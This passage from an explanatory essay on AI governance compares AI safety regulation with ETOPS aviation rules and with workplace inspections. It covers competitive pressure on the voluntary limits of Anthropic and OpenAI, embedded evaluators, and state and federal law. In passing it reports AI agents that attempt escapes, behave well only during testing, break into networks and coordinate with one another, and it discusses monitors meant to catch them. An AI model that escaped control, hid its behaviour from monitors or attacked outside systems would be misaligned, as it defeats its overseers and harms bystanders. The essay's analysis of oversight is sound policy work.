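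| Longest distance from an airport | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

Because r appears twice, a modest improvement in the engines more than makes up for the longer distance. Assuming that the first engine always fails at the farthest point from an airport overstates the risk, while assuming that the engines fail independently understates it.

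Aircraft engines don't always fail independently. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus crossing the Atlantic lost fuel through a leak, and both engines stopped. The crew glided to the Azores and everyone survived. Engine-failure rates would not have predicted this, because the engines worked until the fuel ran out. Because a single problem can stop both engines, the ETOPS rules for twin-engine flights far from an airport restrict airlines from using the same mechanic on both engines during one maintenance visit. They also require extra checks of fuel and other shared systems.

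The FAA can also take permission back. In 2018 it limited some Boeing 787s to 140 minutes, down from as much as 330, after finding that compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines could crack. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours, which could make its own blades fail. The FAA imposed the limit because it knew how both engines could fail, without waiting for that to happen.

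Regulators can also grant approval on the basis of testing instead of experience in service. When Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995, it already had permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, after a test programme designed to reproduce years of ordinary use. The FAA accepted this partly because engineers understood how engines wear out and could accelerate that wear on the ground.

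ETOPS had no control group, so we can't say how many accidents its steps prevented. But it does show that regulators can loosen a restriction gradually without having to guess when a product is "safe enough" in general. Each step gave airlines shorter routes and lower costs, so they had a commercial reason to make their engines more reliable.

### What carries over to AI

The workplace trials apply best to AI, because they concern whether people follow safety rules rather than how one kind of product behaves. An inspector could check whether a test network is really sealed, whether monitors cover all the work they are supposed to, and whether staff act on alerts. Such a visit could have found the open connection behind Anthropic's break-ins. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because OSHA's inspectors knew factory hazards from thousands of earlier visits, while an AI inspector might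 not know what to look for.

The trials also don't support leaving a company to inspect itself. OSHA's inspectors worked for the government and could issue citations, whereas an AI company's reviewers work for the company whose product they review. OSHA does run a voluntary programme whose members have far fewer injuries than average, but Levine pointed out to Congress that firms need a low injury rate to join and stay in. Even if the programme's methods did nothing, some average firms that adopted them would have few injuries by chance, and only those firms could join. Similarly, a low incident rate among AI companies with voluntary frameworks would be weak evidence that the frameworks work if careful companies were the ones that chose to adopt them. Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on aviation's are meant to make reviews independent.

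An approach like ETOPS could work for some AI failures. A developer might let an agent use more tools or work longer without supervision once its rate of attempted escapes had stayed below a set level. Evidence could accumulate quickly, since the FAA normally wants 250,000 engine-hours of service before it grants ETOPS approval on the basis of experience, and a thousand agents running day and night would run for that many hours in about ten and a half days.

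But an engine shutdown is obvious to the crew, who have no reason to hide it. Escape attempts can be counted only if a monitor notices them, and a model might behave well during testing. The FAA also has a fairly good idea of how engine shutdowns lead to crashes, whereas nobody knows how many attempted escapes correspond to one catastrophe. For help with biological weapons, there may be no harmless failure to count at all. An ETOPS-style rule therefore suits an agent's everyday accidents much better than the dangers developers wrote their safety frameworks to address.

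The permission would also have to apply only to a fixed version of the model with fixed tools. Airlines can't put a new type of engine on an aircraft and keep its old approval, and a medicine has the same formula in the pharmacy as it had in the trial. But AI developers retrain their models often. A developer could keep part of the evidence by retesting what is most likely to have changed, but if it had to re-earn every permission from scratch, it would have a strong incentive to stop fixing faults.

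The same difference weakens the lessons from drugs and devices. A ten-month review may be reasonable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for 20 years, but it would outlast many versions of an AI model. The finding about deadlines applies more readily to AI, though the evidence for it is disputed. Reviewers who must decide by a fixed date may leave their doubts unresolved, and an AI launch with customers waiting puts similar pressure on testers. A developer can reduce the risk by postponing the launch when testers find something they can't explain. Philipson and colleagues' balance of life-years does not apply to AI, because it depends on the value of particular drugs and on harms that doctors had already observed.

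These fields differ most from frontier AI in how far a failure can spread. An injury in one factory doesn't cause injuries in the next, and engine trouble on one aircraft doesn't spread to others. A faulty drug is closer to a faulty model, since every patient receives the same defect, but the drug can harm only people who take it, and they can stop. Copies of a model can fail together, pass instructions to one another and attack people who never used them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. When failures are linked, 250,000 incident-free hours from a thousand copies may provide little more evidence of safety than a few hundred hours from one. A regulator who used the ETOPS arithmetic without allowing for this would grant permission far too soon.

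## Do company limits hold under competition?

A voluntary limit is easy for a company to keep until it has a model it wants to train or sell and lacks the safeguards it promised. If rivals go ahead in the meantime, a company that keeps its promise may lose its place in the market. Anthropic, for example, promised to pause, weakened that promise in February 2026, and then delayed a model anyway nine months later.

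### How Anthropic changed its promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models or delay their release whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements. The October 2024 version was more specific. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the required standard.

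Even these versions made some allowance for rivals. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

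Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Previously, if Anthropic couldn't build a required safeguard in time, it had to stop the model. That safeguard may now be only a recommendation, so Anthropic can continue while arguing for it, even if no company has adopted it.

Anthropic's main reason was that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose its influence and its chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

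Supporters of the change also argue that a voluntary practice can be useful even if companies can abandon it, because lawmakers will find it politically and practically easier to require a safeguard that most large developers already use. This is plausible, but more so for safeguards that companies keep using under pressure. If a company drops a safeguard as soon as it becomes expensive, lawmakers may conclude that it was impractical.

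What remains of the pledge is in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay a model past the automated-research threshold only if it has a significant lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't match. Neither condition is likely to be met often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic decides whether a few months is a "significant" lead. As for the second condition, if three competitors each had an independent 70% chance of having strong measures, all three would have them only about a third of the time (0.7³).

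If Anthropic were slightly ahead of one careful rival and one careless one, it would only have to "strongly consider" a pause. Races like this are common, and they are also where a company is most tempted to continue.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a dangerous model by default, but the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

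The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective" than the rival's still allows OpenAI to weaken them considerably. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases a similar model whose filters stop 50%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 80% and still meet the condition. A third company with the same clause could drop to 60%. Both companies would still be more protective than the rival, even though both would have become less safe.

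The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent some of this. The exception makes most sense for misuse, since attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one with weak filters. It should rarely justify weaker protection against accidents, because if one of OpenAI's agents escapes and breaks into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whatever a rival has released.

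The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that competition had changed the company's standards. Anthropic's appendix needs no such exception because in most circumstances the company makes no promise that would require one.

### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before it started. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by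 January.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after the incidents it disclosed in July. The November delay is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic had no new break-in to respond to. It was still under pressure, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

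Anthropic has separately delayed the general release of some frontier models it has already trained until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the delay more broadly, as covering new advanced models, but adds that Anthropic kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable lines. The delay therefore did not stop the company from selling improved products.

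Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research into making later models more capable. Safety and alignment researchers can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei sees the waiting period as a small first step towards preventing a model from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

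The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, which would start at 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. A company that trains a new frontier model every 90 days could use its newest model for capability research 84% of the time with a 14-day wait, but only a third of the time with a 60-day wait. With a 90-day wait, it would always be using the previous model for this research.

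Business Today reports that the company has also moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to security, alignment and monitoring, and that well over 100 are now making the same move. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, and is replacing some outside software with its own.

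All of this comes from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that he presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end any of them without breaking a promise.

### Was it a real delay?

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Smaller-scale research and development is continuing, so the computers are presumably not idle. A comparison with the gaps between Anthropic's earlier pretraining runs would help answer the question, but the company hasn't published one.

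Other commenters found this suspicion unconvincing. One pointed out that moving many researchers from capabilities to safety is expensive, however the company uses its computers. Another thought an employee would probably expose a fake delay because Amodei had announced it so publicly. Both points have some force, but the staff moves seem to be the more reliable sign of a real delay, because people who have joined a security team can't easily work on a new model at the same time.

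The delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic has become. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the increase came from using AI to help with the work. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks of a year and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would make as much progress as in 92 weeks at its old pace, compared with 104 if it never stopped. A full six-week stop would therefore reduce the year's progress by about 12%, and this delay should reduce it by less because research continues.

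But speed relative to rivals matters too. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Amodei puts Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind at most, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

### What rivals did meanwhile

On 18 November, Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) says the model offers frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Google claims that Neon finishes tasks about three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google was also offering Carbon at a promotional price.

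By late November, OpenAI also had a GPT-6.2 generation, and Diario TI reports that the company had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon beats both GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on almost all benchmarks. Anthropic's customers therefore had good alternatives while it was holding models back.

These releases don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Google announced Neon 12 days before Amodei made the delay public, and it must have trained the model well before that. A company responding to the delay could hardly have produced a new frontier model by early December. To tell whether rivals took advantage of it, we would have to see whether they brought forward their training or releases in the following months, though they would have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

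Google was releasing models faster than Anthropic, but it still staged access to their most dangerous abilities. Punto Informatico says Argon, the most powerful model in the family, is still restricted to selected organisations, while anyone can use the other three, though only Hydrogen is free. The Free Press Journal instead says that Neon replaces Argon. Google also reserves a cybersecurity version of Neon for trusted defenders, and says the ordinary version has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon.

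### Did restraint cost Anthropic anything?

Amodei says holdups in launching models, internally and commercially, have led to "costly delays", but Anthropic hasn't given a figure. There is no sound public evidence that customers left because of them. It is too early to look for customers lost to the pretraining delay, since that model would not have been on sale in November. The release hold could have reduced sales immediately. To measure the loss, we would need to know how many customers wanted the withheld models and what they bought instead.

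Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, from about $92 to $106.45. One day's rise can't show that investors liked the delay, because other news also affects the price and Anthropic had been publicly traded for only 11 days. But it counts against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

Anthropic delayed in favourable circumstances, though. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so it could easily afford to wait six weeks. OpenAI, its closest rival, had halted some of its work twice since July, which reduced the risk of falling behind. The delay shows that a rich, leading company will sometimes hold back. A company that was losing money and customers might behave very differently, and voluntary limits will matter most if such a company is close to building a dangerous model.

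### Can competition improve safety?

Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safer practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

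This mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and the mechanism works only for practices that candidates can see. An applicant can more easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports than whether its test networks are actually sealed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some job candidates will praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. He objects mainly to Anthropic's overall strategy of racing to build more capable AI partly so that it can lead on safety, because its competitors respond by racing on both. He considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the strategy speeds up AI development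 without adding enough caution.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes the second point as a reason for Anthropic to slow down. They would mainly need to settle how much influence Anthropic would lose by coming second, which nobody has measured.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, illustrates the argument for staying in the race with a simple example. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic dropped out, the chance of things going badly would rise from 20% to 40%. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every company has a reason to think it would do better than its rivals. If three companies each believe this, all three will race, even though at most one of them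 can be right.

The argument for continuing also assumes that Anthropic's withdrawal would not change how others behave. If withdrawal led governments to impose rules that raised the others' chance of success above 80%, Anthropic should stop.

Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The company doesn't say what evidence would convince it, so outsiders can't tell whether that point has come.

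### Slowing down together

A company that won't delay alone may still delay if its rivals do. Suppose a delay costs it $1 billion if it acts alone, because customers leave, but only $300 million if everyone waits. Suppose too that the delay saves the company $500 million in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits. If p is the chance that its rivals will also wait, the delay pays when

300p + 1,000(1 − p) < 500

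This is true when p is above about 71%, so the company needs good reason to trust the others, but not certainty. Restraint in the race models also depends heavily on what each side can see of the other. A shared limit would help because every company would know when to slow down, and outside checks would help by raising p.

Some pressure for a common limit has come from inside the companies. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter on pacing the frontier. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead.

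OpenAI went further on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Lotz reports that these limits would change over time and that shared safety standards would apply to increasingly powerful models. The statement also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI seems to want companies to keep competing within agreed capability limits.

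Any shared ceiling needs a measure that every company calculates in the same way. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, and that Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

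Suppose a text has only two words to predict, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining, long before anyone can test how much the finished model could help an attacker. It is also a single number, so a company would have less room to argue about whether it had crossed the threshold.

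A ceiling based on perplexity has weaknesses too. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and divide it into words or characters in the same way. The text would also have to stay hidden, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model gains in reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks rather than for predicting text. If the ceiling applied only to perplexity, companies could stay under it and compete in post-training instead.

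Amodei prefers legislation to voluntary limits because, he argues, a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Pacing is one of the five principles he proposes for that legislation. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on the computing power companies may use. The law would block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them.

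OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, relies on standards agreed among companies and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI. This would probably be quicker than passing a law. But if one of four companies leaves a voluntary agreement, the other three must again decide whether to hold back while a rival goes ahead. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also breach competition law, a problem legislation could avoid.

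An American agreement of either kind leaves out China, which is a serious objection to a long halt but a weaker one to a six-week delay if Amodei is right about the gap. He thinks chip export controls can help preserve that gap while companies slow down, and he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

### Do the leaders gain from the rules?

Critics suspect that large AI companies favour strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

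He replies that the rules can exempt small companies. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, notes that he cites California and New York laws with provisions that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. Lawfare concludes that we should judge the rules less by their text than by what companies experience. That seems right, though these laws are too new to provide much evidence.

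The charge that leading companies support safety rules to protect their own position fits some rules better than others. Expensive testing and paperwork favour companies with large budgets. A ceiling on capability favours followers, who can catch up while the leader is stopped. A waiting period also affects the leader first, because the leader is the first to have a much more capable model. Anthropic's request for a 60-to-90-day wait would therefore be odd if the company wanted only to protect its position.

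Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law, says Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, also mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, made known in October, that would have overridden state laws. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind between the draft and the essay. The bills it supports from now on will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay is.

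## Who checks that the limits are applied?

Companies still do most of this checking themselves, though outsiders have begun to check whether companies follow their published safety frameworks. Researchers have rated the text of these frameworks, but a company can ignore a thorough framework or strictly follow a weak one. Nobody has measured the frameworks' effect on harm.

### How good are the frameworks on paper?

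In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each criterion on a scale from 0%, for a framework that didn't mention it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Saying that the company "may" do something earned less than saying that it will.

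Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and a company at the median could triple its score to 54% by copying the best passage from any existing framework on each criterion.

The researchers chose a demanding standard, and the low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but some gaps are still worrying. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

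The companies' ranking depends on the raters' choices. They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, put Google far ahead of Meta because it also counted factors such as safety research. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, and the current version might well score lower for firmness.

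A company can score well without being safe. It gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an audit even if it picks a weak auditor. It may also do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks reduce risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely checked compliance.

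### Have companies kept their promises?

The easiest promise to check is a promise to publish test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, some weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. In August 2025, xAI published a card and its final framework, which left out the specific capability thresholds in the draft. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

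In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as reaching the High level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that the framework required for such a model, and so had broken SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

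OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company wrote the rule, released the model, and then decided what the rule meant. The interpretation would be more credible if OpenAI had published it before it had a product ready to release.

Anthropic faces a harder question: whether it has crossed its own threshold for automated research, which it defines partly as a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In a public report in August 2026, it estimated that AI had made its research much faster but had not doubled its speed. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one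 of its indicators.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR then estimated for itself that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

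Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised an analysis of where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The measurement doesn't establish whether the threshold of two has been passed, because its interval includes that value. This matters because Anthropic's policy requires outside review of some reports on models past the threshold.

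### Evaluators inside the companies

Because METR had been allowed to see the private estimate, the public learned how close it was to two. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its work, or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research tests models for deception and has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the record of 2026 supports it.

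At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

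Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code, training data,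 monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on the task.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter employees with something damaging to report from approaching the team.

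OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He accepts that the terms may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which large developers promised to use independent auditors or evaluators.

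Independence is a problem at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to serve as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they do other significant business with. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, which seems better.

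Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him calling the arrangement "a pilot". If six people each read 50 transcripts a day, they would need 470 days to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. They can use AI to search the transcripts, but the result would then depend on how well the AI searches. They may do better to check whether Anthropic's own monitoring works than to repeat it.

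Neither programme has published much yet. OpenAI's assessors have mostly described what they intend to do. The most substantial publication so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

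McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster, and so increased the danger. The concern is reasonable, but a company could cite it to withhold almost anything about how it builds its models. Another evaluator would offer some protection by reading the full text under the same restrictions and saying publicly whether the conclusions followed.

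### What the law requires

In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from states. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents, but developers don't need permission to release a model.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When |
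|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework that covers internal use, and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
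| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Disclose safety procedures and tests; report critical incidents | Passed in early 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Give the government access for up to 30 days before release | Order signed in June 2026, framework finished by early August |

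The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, and a model just reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations this year, an equally capable model could be trained next year with about 3.3 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. Reinforcement learning after the main training run can also add dangerous abilities with relatively little computing.

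SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

The European rules deal with this better. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which specifies what the developer's framework must contain. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

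### Secret standards and open-ended review

The federal government's review of new models is the least transparent of these arrangements. President Trump's order of June 2026 assigned its design to a group led by the National Security Agency. The government finished the framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to release the results or say who took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

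Some secrecy makes sense, because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them, and a published list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified methods, as De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. For example, exporters of encryption knew which key lengths needed approval without knowing how the government assessed them. The government could likewise tell AI developers which abilities trigger a review.

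She also objects to how much discretion the order gives the government. It allows up to 30 days for a review without defining when that period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when it ends. During the summer, about 100 organisations were approved to use restricted models under criteria the government did not publish. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum review period, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the period expires.

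Under release by default, a reviewer who finds something odd on day 29 may have to let the model through. Critics of the FDA's deadlines fear the same with drugs. De Mooy would let the government restrict the model for longer if it names a legal power and states its grounds. This would let an urgent case continue but make delay for its own sake harder.

A more basic complaint is that the order amounts to a licensing system that Congress never passed. Legally, an executive order can't create new licences or penalties, and a company may refuse to take part. But De Mooy thinks the companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, they need the government's approval in practice, without the published standards or appeals that a licensing law would normally provide.

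### When the government switched off Anthropic's models

The government also has stronger powers than the voluntary order. In the summer of 2026, it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, by De Mooy's count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted release in the same period.

This gives some support to the case for emergency powers. The government stopped a leading company's models without waiting for a new law, which voluntary frameworks can't guarantee. If a model were helping people carry out attacks at the time, nineteen days might matter a great deal.

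But the government had published no criteria for the shutdown and no process for restoring access to the models. Universities, banks and health systems that had built services on them lost an important supplier without warning. Other developers couldn't tell what to change to avoid the same treatment. A company that fears a shutdown may also become less willing to report its near misses, unless the law protects companies that do.

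We can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm. If serious incidents involving these models happened independently about once a month, there would still be a 53% chance of none in nineteen days (e^(−19/30)). The break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed happened in its own tests, so cutting off customers would not have prevented them.

### Proposals for stronger rules

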